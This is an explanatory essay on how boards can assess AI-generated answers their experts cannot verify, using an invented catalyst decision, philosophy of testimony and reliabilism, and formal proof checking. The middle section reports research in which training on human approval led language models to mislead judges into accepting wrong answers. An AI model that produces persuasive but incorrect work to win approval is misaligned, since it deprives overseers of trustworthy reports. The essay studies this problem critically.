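# How boards can judge AI-generated answers that their own experts cannot verify

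## The problem: an important answer that nobody can confirm

A board of directors is responsible to shareholders for the direction of a company. It appoints the chief executive, guides strategy and oversees the largest financial commitments. Some of the material for those decisions now comes from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can give answers that go beyond what the company's own specialists can follow. An *unverifiable answer* is one that no reviewer available to the board can confirm or refute by examining it. It may be new knowledge or a mistake stated confidently, and the board may have to act before anyone can tell which.

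### How advice reaches a board

Directors have seldom been able to redo the work they rely on. When a company considers a new plant, engineers design it and estimate its cost, the finance department turns the estimate into a forecast, and managers present the forecast to the board. A bank or consultancy may add an outside opinion. The directors then vote on work from several professions, and no director belongs to all of them.

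The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2025) is a non-binding international standard that governments last revised in 2023. It assumes that non-executive directors, who hold no management post, do not typically see what managers see. The OECD therefore recommends giving them access to people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and to independent advice at the company's expense. It also recommends telling directors about the possible shortcomings of any complex risk models the company relies on.

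American boards may rely on what management tells them unless there are red flags, according to *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (2025) by Larcker, Seru and colleagues. Company law attaches conditions to this reliance. A board that approved only what its members could calculate for themselves could hardly approve a refinery or a drug trial. Still, relying on management has often failed. Larcker and colleagues list failures in financial reporting, product liability and the choice of chief executives, and they trace the underlying problem to the flow of information between management and the board. If they are right, somebody in the company usually knew, or could have found out, what the directors didn't know.

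### What changes when the source is an AI system

Ordinary expert advice comes from a person who did the work. The board cannot check an engineer's calculation, but the engineer can explain it and a second engineer can repeat it. When an AI system produces an answer that nobody can verify, no person did the work. The managers who bring the answer to the board, and the experts who advise them, cannot check it either.

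Carelessness is a separate and common problem. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it. Those employees could often have looked the matter up, but there is no source to check an unverifiable answer against, whether because of its length, its unfamiliar method or a lack of data.

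On October 26th 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Five outside physicists, on a committee convened by OpenAI, said on November 10th that they were satisfied. Yet according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they wrote of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They could accept the result because the model had also produced a formal proof, about a million lines of code that a program called Lean can check line by line. The committee had to establish that the code proved the right theorem.

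Few business questions come with code like that. An answer that proposes a drug, forecasts demand or describes a new industrial process contains claims about the physical or commercial world, and no program can verify those from the text alone.

### The running example

The following case is invented, and its figures stay the same throughout. A chemicals company asks an AI system for a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. The system returns a composition, a recipe and a prediction of how the material will perform. The company's chemists study the proposal but can neither explain why the material should work nor find anything that rules it out.

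Converting the plant to the new catalyst would gain 80 million dollars net if the catalyst works and lose 40 million if it does not. Experiments may still change the board's estimate of the odds, but rereading the proposal will not, and the chemists can tell the board nothing more about whether it is correct.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most general-purpose AI systems rest on a language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It adds a likely piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until its probabilities fit a very large body of existing text, a stage called *pretraining*. They then adjust it further to make its replies useful, which is called *post-training*. This often involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),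 in which people judge sample answers and developers strengthen the tendencies that produced the answers judged good. Newer systems may also work through long intermediate steps, search the web or run code before replying.

A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model of May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

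Their explanation begins with the difference between patterns and isolated facts. Correct spelling recurs in millions of sentences, so a model learns it thoroughly in pretraining. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the training text contains it, preferably more than once. A model can therefore learn how a correct answer sounds even if its training text never contained the answer.

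Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing a statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output has a floor:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is the model's error rate when it uses its own probabilities to tell valid statements from false ones in an equal mix of the two. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining keeps small. For one person's birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that knows nothing about the birthday spreads its probability evenly, so it misjudges half the mix and δ is zero. The floor on err is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a blind guess is wrong. A more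 practical consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

It is less clear how far this applies to a catalyst. Chemistry has regularities, and a model that has learned them might extrapolate correctly to a material nobody has made. The theorem gives no error rate for that kind of question, but it implies that clean training data would not be enough to guarantee true answers.

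Post-training corrects many errors but also gives models an incentive to guess. Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined were graded this way. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which also encourages guessing.

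Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and co-authors that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues respond to such arguments that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined all others. The two positions seem compatible, because Kalai's system avoids hallucination by declining any question outside its list. Such a system is little help to a company that wants an answer to a question nobody has settled.

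The same *System Hallucination Scale* paper points to evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they give a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. But post-training can make calibration worse, and a confident tone in the finished product is even weaker evidence than these probabilities that an answer is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

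In experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, people trusted fluent, well-structured output more, whether or not it was correct. They also trusted output more when it had references, even fabricated ones. Good prose on a technical subject is at least some sign that a human author has studied it. But a language model writes false answers as fluently as true ones, so fluency cannot help a director tell them apart.

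### What the answer may be

The proposal on the board's table has one of four statuses, and from the outside they can look identical.

- True and new: the catalyst works, and nobody knew of it before.
- True but already known: the catalyst works, and somebody described it in an old patent or a forgotten thesis.
- False by honest error: the system made a slip, and nothing in its training favoured that slip over any other.
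- False because training rewarded answers that looked good: the proposal has the features that persuade reviewers, and it does not work.

A board is lucky if an answer turns out to be already known, although another company may own the rights to it. Once someone finds the source, the board can verify the answer through the existing literature and the people who have tested it. An answer can also combine new and old work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicists who reviewed it complain that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

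An honest error can be tiny and still invalidate an argument. OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints on October 6th 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the argument of one paper and affected two related ones. The company revised 14 others. A whole profession was reading those papers, but far fewer people see a confidential proposal to a board.

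*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence for the fourth status. It reports an experiment in which people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human approval. Approval rose after training, but correctness did not necessarily rise with it. The judges' error rate went from 42.9% to 58.5% on question-answering, which is worse than chance, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. In particular, they accepted more wrong answers as correct. A model trained with a different reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than the training method itself. The models tested are now old, and the figures should not be applied to current ones. The mechanism is still a concern for the catalyst, because an ordinary error may occur anywhere, including where a chemist would notice it, whereas training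 on approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss.

The four statuses assume that everyone agrees on what the answer claims, but they may not. Douglas and colleagues judged that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the result is still not the existence proof that the official prize problem asks for. Similarly, a catalyst could perform exactly as described in a flask but fail in the plant.

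An answer may also be right even if the explanation given with it doesn't support it. OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, consisted of a paper and a formal proof. A Cambridge-led team found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, although the team's leader thinks the formal proof does reflect a solution. Similarly, if the chemists refuted the AI's explanation of why the catalyst works, the catalyst might still work.

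### The two mistakes

A board can rely on a false answer or discard a true one. Researchers who study trust in machines call the attitudes behind these mistakes *overtrust*, which is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and *undertrust*, which is relying too little on a capable system. In the example, either mistake would do harm.

| | The catalyst works | The catalyst does not work |
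|---|---|---|
| The board converts the plant | gains $80 million | loses $40 million |
| The board rejects the proposal | forgoes $80 million | loses nothing |

Well-meaning experts can push a board towards the second mistake. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the 722 papers, on a favourite problem of his, and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. That may be sound policy for a journal, which exists to be read. But the theorem may still be true, and a company can profit from a catalyst even if nobody understands how it works.

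General impressions of AI are no better a guide, because they don't depend on whether a particular answer is true. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust in the models, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. One participant said that after seeing a single example of a hallucination, she felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given her.

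The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to discover. A failed conversion appears in the accounts as a loss of 40 million dollars, and the minutes record which directors approved it. If the board rejects a catalyst that would have worked, nobody will find out unless a competitor later builds a plant around it. Directors who mainly want to avoid blame will therefore lean towards rejection, even though in this case the forgone gain is twice the possible loss.

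## What could justify relying on an answer nobody understands

To avoid both mistakes, a board needs grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer that do not depend on understanding it. Philosophers call the grounds that make a belief reasonable, rather than a lucky guess, its *justification*. They were debating how people can justify relying on answers they don't understand long before language models existed, because laypeople rely on specialists and scientists have relied for decades on computations too long for anyone to read.

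### Relying on someone who has the evidence

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it does not have the evidence for it. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and he believes relativity theory although he struggled with freshman calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the mathematics. In his view, a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. She need not be able to repeat the expert's inquiry, assess the evidence or even understand it. If only first-hand evidence counted, Hardwig says, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

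He also thinks that a rational layperson should defer to the expert even when her objection still seems good to her. She may raise it, but only someone with the expert's training can judge what it is worth. She may, however, refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments.

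On this account, the layperson's reasons show only that the expert knows the subject, and are not evidence for the claim itself. A chain of trust must therefore end with someone who has that evidence. For example, a director may trust the head of research, who trusts a chemist, who trusts a published measurement. The chain can be any length, provided that somebody took the measurement.

The evidence may also be spread across many people. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows it even though no single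 member does.

In the catalyst case, the chain runs from the directors to the chemists and ends at an AI system. The best argument for treating the system as the expert is that Hardwig defines experts by sustained and relevant inquiry, not by their reputation or by being right. If the system simulated the catalyst's surface or compared measurements from thousands of reactions, it did something like an inquiry, and the company can ask for the records. If it produced the recipe from patterns in text, nobody has investigated this material. Treating the system as the expert would also make the chemists laypeople, so their doubts about the recipe would count for little.

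Human experts also have something to lose. An engineer whose plant fails may never work again, and Hardwig describes the horror among scientists when a colleague turns out to be a fraud. An AI system has no career, and although its developer has a reputation to protect, one wrong answer about a catalyst is unlikely to damage it much. If training rewarded the system for answers that reviewers liked, that may affect its advice much as a conflict of interest would.

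The reasons a chemist gives are normally the ones that persuaded her, but *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a language model's written reasoning often did not reflect how it had reached its answer. The system's account of why the catalyst should work is therefore poor evidence of how it arrived at the recipe. Hardwig's argument can justify relying on the people and records behind an AI answer, where there are any, but it gives little support to relying on the text alone.

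### When nobody can follow the computation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes this to mean that the person cannot access and check every step of the justification. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do the same for most scientific computing. A sceptic may conclude that nobody has good reason to believe the results.

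Another philosopher, Julian Newman, replied that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering, and that well-designed software has modules that people can inspect. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering itself hides detail, because programmers deliberately keep the lower levels of a system out of sight. Neural networks, including language models, are an even harder case. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first course often program part of the training procedure themselves, and that anyone with the trained model can look up every number in it. But in general nobody can work out what rule those numbers follow.

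The most famous dispute about such computations concerns the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Francis Guthrie came upon the problem in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England, according to Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) outlines their strategy. If some map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list of 1,834. A computer ran for more than a month and showed that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map, so no map needs a fifth colour. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

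In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had changed mathematics. As Duede and Davey report his argument, mathematicians can believe the theorem only if they also believe that carefully written programs reliably produce true statements. That belief about equipment rests on experience rather than pure reasoning, so he concluded that running the program was an experiment and that the theorem is empirical knowledge. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the theorem is empirical knowledge but saw nothing new in that, because they thought mathematics had always been partly empirical.

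Tyler Burge disagreed. A mathematician who remembers proving a step is entitled to rely on that memory without first testing how good her memory is, unless she has a reason for doubt. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way. It did what they would have done by hand, only faster, and at any moment they could in principle say which case it was checking and how. They needed tests to get the machine working properly, but their grounds for the theorem were the reasoning it carried out for them. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* describes the program in similar terms.

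Mathematicians have mixed reasons for believing a proof. According to *the four color theorem* (2009), a blog post, the original proof had several faulty details that needed fixing, and a newer proof also depends on extensive computation. The blogger tends to believe the original proof but has no first-hand knowledge of it, though he knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming. Hardwig would recognise this as a chain of trust that ends with people who did the work.

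Burge's argument has a limit that matters for the catalyst. He imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Other people could not simply take the genius's word, because they could not recognise the reasoning as a version of their own. At most, they could believe the genius because of a good record. Duede and Davey put language models in the same position. They imagine a neural network that has never misclassified a map-colouring problem and now classifies all 1,834 cases as passing. Mathematicians would have strong reason to believe the result but would not have mathematical knowledge of it.

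A chemicals company acts on ordinary evidence every day and does not need mathematical knowledge, so the disagreement between Tymoczko and Burge makes no practical difference for the catalyst. Tymoczko would want evidence that the system is reliable because he would want it for any program, and Burge would want it because nobody can follow the system's reasoning. Neither would let a board presume the recipe is correct just because the chemists have found nothing wrong with it.

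Duede and Davey offer a way to justify relying on a proof from an opaque system. If the system writes the proof in formal steps, a simple program that people understand can check each one. The Yang–Mills committee could accept a proof this way without fully understanding it. Duede and Davey leave open whether scientists can do something similar outside mathematics.

### Trusting a process because it is reliable

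Another answer to the sceptic is that people can be justified in relying on a process that usually gets things right, even if nobody understands it. Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another.

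Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computers and call the result *computational reliabilism*. Researchers may believe the results of a simulation if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. In Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking so. This makes their version more useful to a board, which has to defend its decision. They name four sources of such reasons:

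- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several models with different structures and look for results that all of them share.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Methods that have worked before lend support to the systems built with them, and known failures show what to avoid.
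- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose the assumptions and decide what range of results is credible.

Durán and Formanek give more weight to verification and validation than to expert judgement, which is usually weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. Expert judgement counts for more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two epidemic models for Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, and the other whole populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the population model predicted 5% to 10% more infections. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers had good reason to trust the timing. The agreement was informative because the models worked so differently. Agreement between two language models trained on much the same text would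 offer less reassurance.

For the catalyst, verification is hardly possible, because nobody gave the AI system a mathematical model of catalysis to compute. The company could validate the system by comparing its earlier predictions with measured results. It could check robustness by running a conventional physics simulation of the same material. The chemists' failure to find a fault falls under expert knowledge and is weak evidence on its own.

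A good score may also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016, using more than 1,850 identity photographs, to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original score was not just due to overfitting.

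Durán argues that the program still gave nobody a reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, but the program considered only facial features. He therefore wants further signs of reliability, including a sound connection to established science and a community of researchers who test, repeat and dispute the results. His argument may go too far, since a predictor that kept succeeding on new and varied groups would deserve some weight even if nobody knew why it worked. But he also doubts that this program would keep succeeding on such groups. A catalyst system could have a similar flaw if, for example, it was good at predicting which materials chemists publish papers about but much worse at predicting which ones work in an industrial plant.

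The most serious objection to reliabilism concerns new cases. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, but a discovery may be valuable because it is unlike anything before it. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for diagnosing cancer and recommending treatment. He describes it as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. The mismatch shows that hospitals could not assume the American record would carry over, though it does not prove that Watson was wrong. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

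Suppose the AI system has correctly predicted the performance of a hundred known catalysts. That record is relevant to a new catalyst whose composition lies between theirs, but the board may learn very little from it if the new catalyst contains an element that none of the hundred contained.

A reliabilist can reply that every prediction is new in some respect and engineers extrapolate all the time. But a conventional simulation usually rests on equations that scientists have reason to trust beyond the tested range, and a language model provides no such equations. So the board would need to know how often the system has been right about questions that were new when it answered them.

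### Separating the idea from its justification

Reliability matters less if the AI system only has to suggest the catalyst. Since at least Hans Reichenbach in 1938, philosophers of science have distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which scientists establish whether it is true. An idea that came from a dream can still pass every test. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when people treat a neural network's output as a finding or base a high-stakes decision on it, and need not do so when the output only guides the search.

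One of his cases concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and its algebraic properties. They trained a network to predict one algebraic property, called the signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They identified the three measurements that contributed most to its success and used them to formulate a conjecture. They then constructed counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't use the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

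In another case, geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its success in explaining and predicting aftershocks, regardless of how the network worked.

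Language models can play the same part. Duede and Davey describe a project on *cap sets*, sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote programs to construct such sets, another program scored the results, and the model then used the best programs to write new ones. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians could check the set even though it was hard to find.

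The catalyst fits this pattern well. The chemists can make a sample and measure its performance, and if it works, the measurements are a reason to trust it wherever the recipe came from. This is probably the most useful position for a chemicals company because it requires so little of the AI system.

This approach requires confirmation before the company commits, which may not be possible for a twenty-year demand forecast. The quality of the source also still matters, because the company cannot make every material that an AI system proposes and has to choose which to pursue. Duede accepts that a model's record can guide that choice. Finally, the confirmation must be able to expose the likely errors. If training has favoured mistakes that reviewers miss, another round of review is a poor test.

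Duede and Durán disagree about what to do when there is no outside confirmation. Duede holds that an output used as a finding in its own right needs a justification that, for now, only insight into the network could provide. He says good scores on test data typically fall short of what most disciplines demand. Durán replies, in effect, that insight into the network would not be enough. Knowing exactly how the face classifier reached its verdicts would explain its score, but it would not show that a face reveals whether someone is a criminal. A board can act on Durán's view more easily, since it can at least collect evidence of reliability, but Duede's doubts are a reason to risk less on the strength of that evidence.

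### The demand that a person understand and endorse the answer

All these positions allow a board, in some circumstances, to rely on an answer that nobody understands. Liu and colleagues are stricter about important decisions. They argue that even if AI systems could check their own work perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a human endorser, "someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use." Checking can show that an answer is correct, but it does not make anyone accountable for acting on it.

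They propose that organisations turn what an AI system has learned into short records that people can examine. Each would state a claim, the evidence for it, its limits and who has validated it. In their example, an engineer endorses a warning about a way of connecting software to a database. She bases it on 12 incident reports and limits it to web services. A colleague later finds an exception and adds it. They answer the objection that human approval would slow everything down by saying that only high-stakes claims need expert scrutiny. A board rarely has to judge an answer as important as the catalyst, so the delay should be tolerable.

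If the endorser must understand why the catalyst works, the company would have to reject it even after a thousand successful runs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Hardwig's physics paper would also fail this standard, since none of its 99 authors understood the whole experiment. It is more reasonable to require the endorser to understand what the answer claims, what evidence supports it and what that evidence doesn't cover. A chemist could meet this requirement once there were test results. For a large project, several people might each endorse the part they know.

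Liu and colleagues distinguish between understanding a claim and verifying it. A person may follow an explanation easily and still be unable to establish whether it is true.

A named chemist also has a reputation to lose, which the AI system does not, so she has a reason to look for faults before endorsing its answer. But her endorsement is not evidence that the catalyst works. If she cannot assess the answer, her endorsement may even do harm by making a guess look like an expert opinion.

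### What the board would need in hand

These positions are largely compatible, so a board can ask for what several of them require. At present the catalyst satisfies none of them.

| Reason for relying on the answer | What the board would need | In the catalyst case |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the evidence (Hardwig) | The names of the people who hold it, and reasons to think them competent and disinterested | Records of experiments or simulations, and a chemist competent to assess them |
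| Specialists can follow the computation (Burge; Duede and Davey) | An account of what the program did, or a successful check by a simpler program that they understand | At most, a check of individual calculations in the proposal |
| The process is reliable (Durán and Formanek) | Its record on comparable questions, with the failures included | Earlier predictions beside measured results, and an argument that the new material resembles those already tested |
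| Something else confirms the answer (Duede) | Results that would persuade a reader who did not know where the idea came from | Measurements on a sample, followed by a small trial under plant conditions |
| A person endorses it (Liu and colleagues) | A signed statement of the claim, the evidence and its limits | A named chemist's account of what the tests showed and which conditions they left out |

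## Separating what can be checked from what cannot

A board needs such grounds only for claims that nobody can check directly, and there may be fewer of these than managers think. People sometimes call an answer unverifiable when nobody has tried to verify it. The board should therefore ask what is stopping the reviewers, and then have management divide the answer into parts that different people can check.

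### Why nobody has checked it

There are five common obstacles, and each has its own remedy.

Lack of time is the easiest obstacle to remove, since a board with 40 million dollars at risk can usually give its experts a week to check an answer. In January 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger took a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, to OpenAI. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), a public model proposed an answer and an internal one proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing a paper.

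If nobody in the company has the skill to check an answer, the company can hire someone who does. One of OpenAI's models produced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that some computing problems have no fast solution. OpenAI then asked a group that includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to examine the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A chemicals company could send its recipe to a university laboratory that specialises in catalysts. It should choose the laboratory itself rather than take the AI supplier's suggestion, and sign a confidentiality agreement before sending the recipe.

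Reviewers may also lack access to the data the system used, the code it ran or the records of its work. The board should demand these, preferably in the contract with the supplier. Access can help quickly. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups used AI agents to write their own explanations of the Yang–Mills proof within hours of the committee of physicists publishing its code. A supplier may have good reasons to refuse access, such as trade secrets, but the board should still treat whatever depends on the missing material as unchecked.

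Nobody can compare a twenty-year demand forecast with sales that haven't happened, and waiting twenty years would defeat its purpose. But the same forecast implies sales figures for next year. The board can ask for those figures in writing and make later spending depend on how closely actual sales match them.

Finally, the reasoning may be impossible for any human to follow, even with unlimited time and full access. The company then needs either a program that checks each step or evidence that does not depend on the reasoning, such as the system's track record or a test of the conclusion. This is the hardest obstacle to get around, so managers should rule out the other four first.

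Several of these obstacles apply to the catalyst. The company's chemists have already studied the proposal, so time isn't the problem. They may not specialise in this kind of material, but an outside laboratory might recognise it. If the AI system ran simulations, the supplier may have the records. Nobody has measured the material because nobody has made it yet, though a laboratory could. The explanation of why the catalyst should work is the part most likely to remain unverifiable after these steps, but the company doesn't need it.

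### An unchecked report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The government had agreed to pay about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a professor he knew of with a book that did not exist. He then found other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte had corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to return part of its fee.

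These errors were easy to check. Anyone with a library catalogue could have looked for the book, and anyone with a copy of the judgment could have searched it for the quotation. Rudge did not need to see the model or know how it worked.

The government department that commissioned the report said the corrections did not change its substance or recommendations. That is possible, since a conclusion can be sound even if a reference cited for it is false. But the errors are still a reason to doubt the rest of the report, because people who did not look up the references may not have checked claims that are harder to verify.

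A librarian could look up every source in the catalyst proposal in a day or two. A chemist should then read the important ones, because a real paper may not contain the measurement the proposal attributes to it. Both checks should happen before the directors see the proposal, because even false references are persuasive.

### The parts of an answer

References are only one part of an answer. The table divides an answer into five parts and lists who or what could check each one.

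| Part | What to establish | Who or what can check it | In the catalyst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | The inputs are real, and the answer reports them correctly | A librarian, the owner of a database, or someone who can repeat a measurement | A librarian finds each cited paper, and a chemist compares the figures |
| Reasoning | The conclusion follows from the data | A specialist, a second calculation or, in mathematics, a program such as Lean | Chemists redo the quantities and energy balances, but cannot check the explanation of why the material works |
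| Exact conclusion | What the answer claims, under which conditions, and whether it is true | An engineer can pin down the wording, but usually only a measurement can show whether it is true | The company writes down the composition, temperature, yield and lifetime, and then measures a sample |
| Novelty | Nobody has published or patented it already | A patent attorney, a literature search and researchers in the field | A search for the composition and its close relatives |
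| Fit to the company's case | The conclusion applies to this company | The people who would have to use it | Plant engineers compare the stated conditions with their raw materials, pressures and shutdowns |

A failure means something different in each row. If a cited measurement was invented, the reasoning that relied on it loses its support, though the conclusion may still be true. If the proposal assumes pure raw materials but the plant's contain sulphur, which ruins many catalysts, the company should not convert the plant, even if the chemistry is right. If the composition appears in an old patent, the catalyst is more likely to work but may belong to somebody else.

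Checking even part of an argument can help a good deal. Suppose an argument depends on 20 steps, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If reviewers confirm 15 of them, only five remain in doubt, and the chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

That calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in the steps reviewers can check and the steps they cannot. If training has favoured answers that reviewers approve of, errors may be concentrated in the unchecked steps, and the true figure could be well below 90%. Directors should be particularly careful not to trust an unchecked part because the parts around it are correct, since correct references and arithmetic do not show that the catalyst will last a year in the plant.

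### What a formal proof guarantees

In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check the reasoning if someone supplies a formal proof, as OpenAI did for Yang–Mills theory. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof in Lean's language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, results already proved and a few basic assumptions called *axioms*. Fluent writing does not affect the result, so the check works equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

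An author can still leave gaps in a proof that Lean accepts. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of code for the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Its rules forbid solutions from using the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without a proof, and allow only three standard axioms. A short command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a reviewer who cannot follow the proof can still see what it assumes.

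People used Lean to check difficult proofs before AI systems could write them. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Peter Scholze was not entirely sure of one of his proofs, and Johan Commelin thought translating it into Lean could take a year or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra produced and checked a Lean version of the company's Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. If a question is mathematical, it may now be reasonable for a board to ask for a formal proof along with the answer.

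Lean guarantees only that the theorem in the code follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. People have to decide whether that theorem is the one they care about. They can usually do so without reading the proof, because the theorem and its definitions are much shorter. But writing a theorem correctly in code can be difficult. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warns that its Yang–Mills statement is incomplete and not a valid target for a proof.

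A formal proof also does not establish that its assumptions describe the physical world. Engineers might prove that the pressure in the converted plant can never exceed a safe limit. But if the equations in the code left out a valve, the proof would not show that the real plant is safe, and Lean could not detect the omission.

### How the physicists checked the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI dated the written Yang–Mills proof to September 9th in its announcement, which the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The company postponed the release until the formal version was complete, on October 16th.

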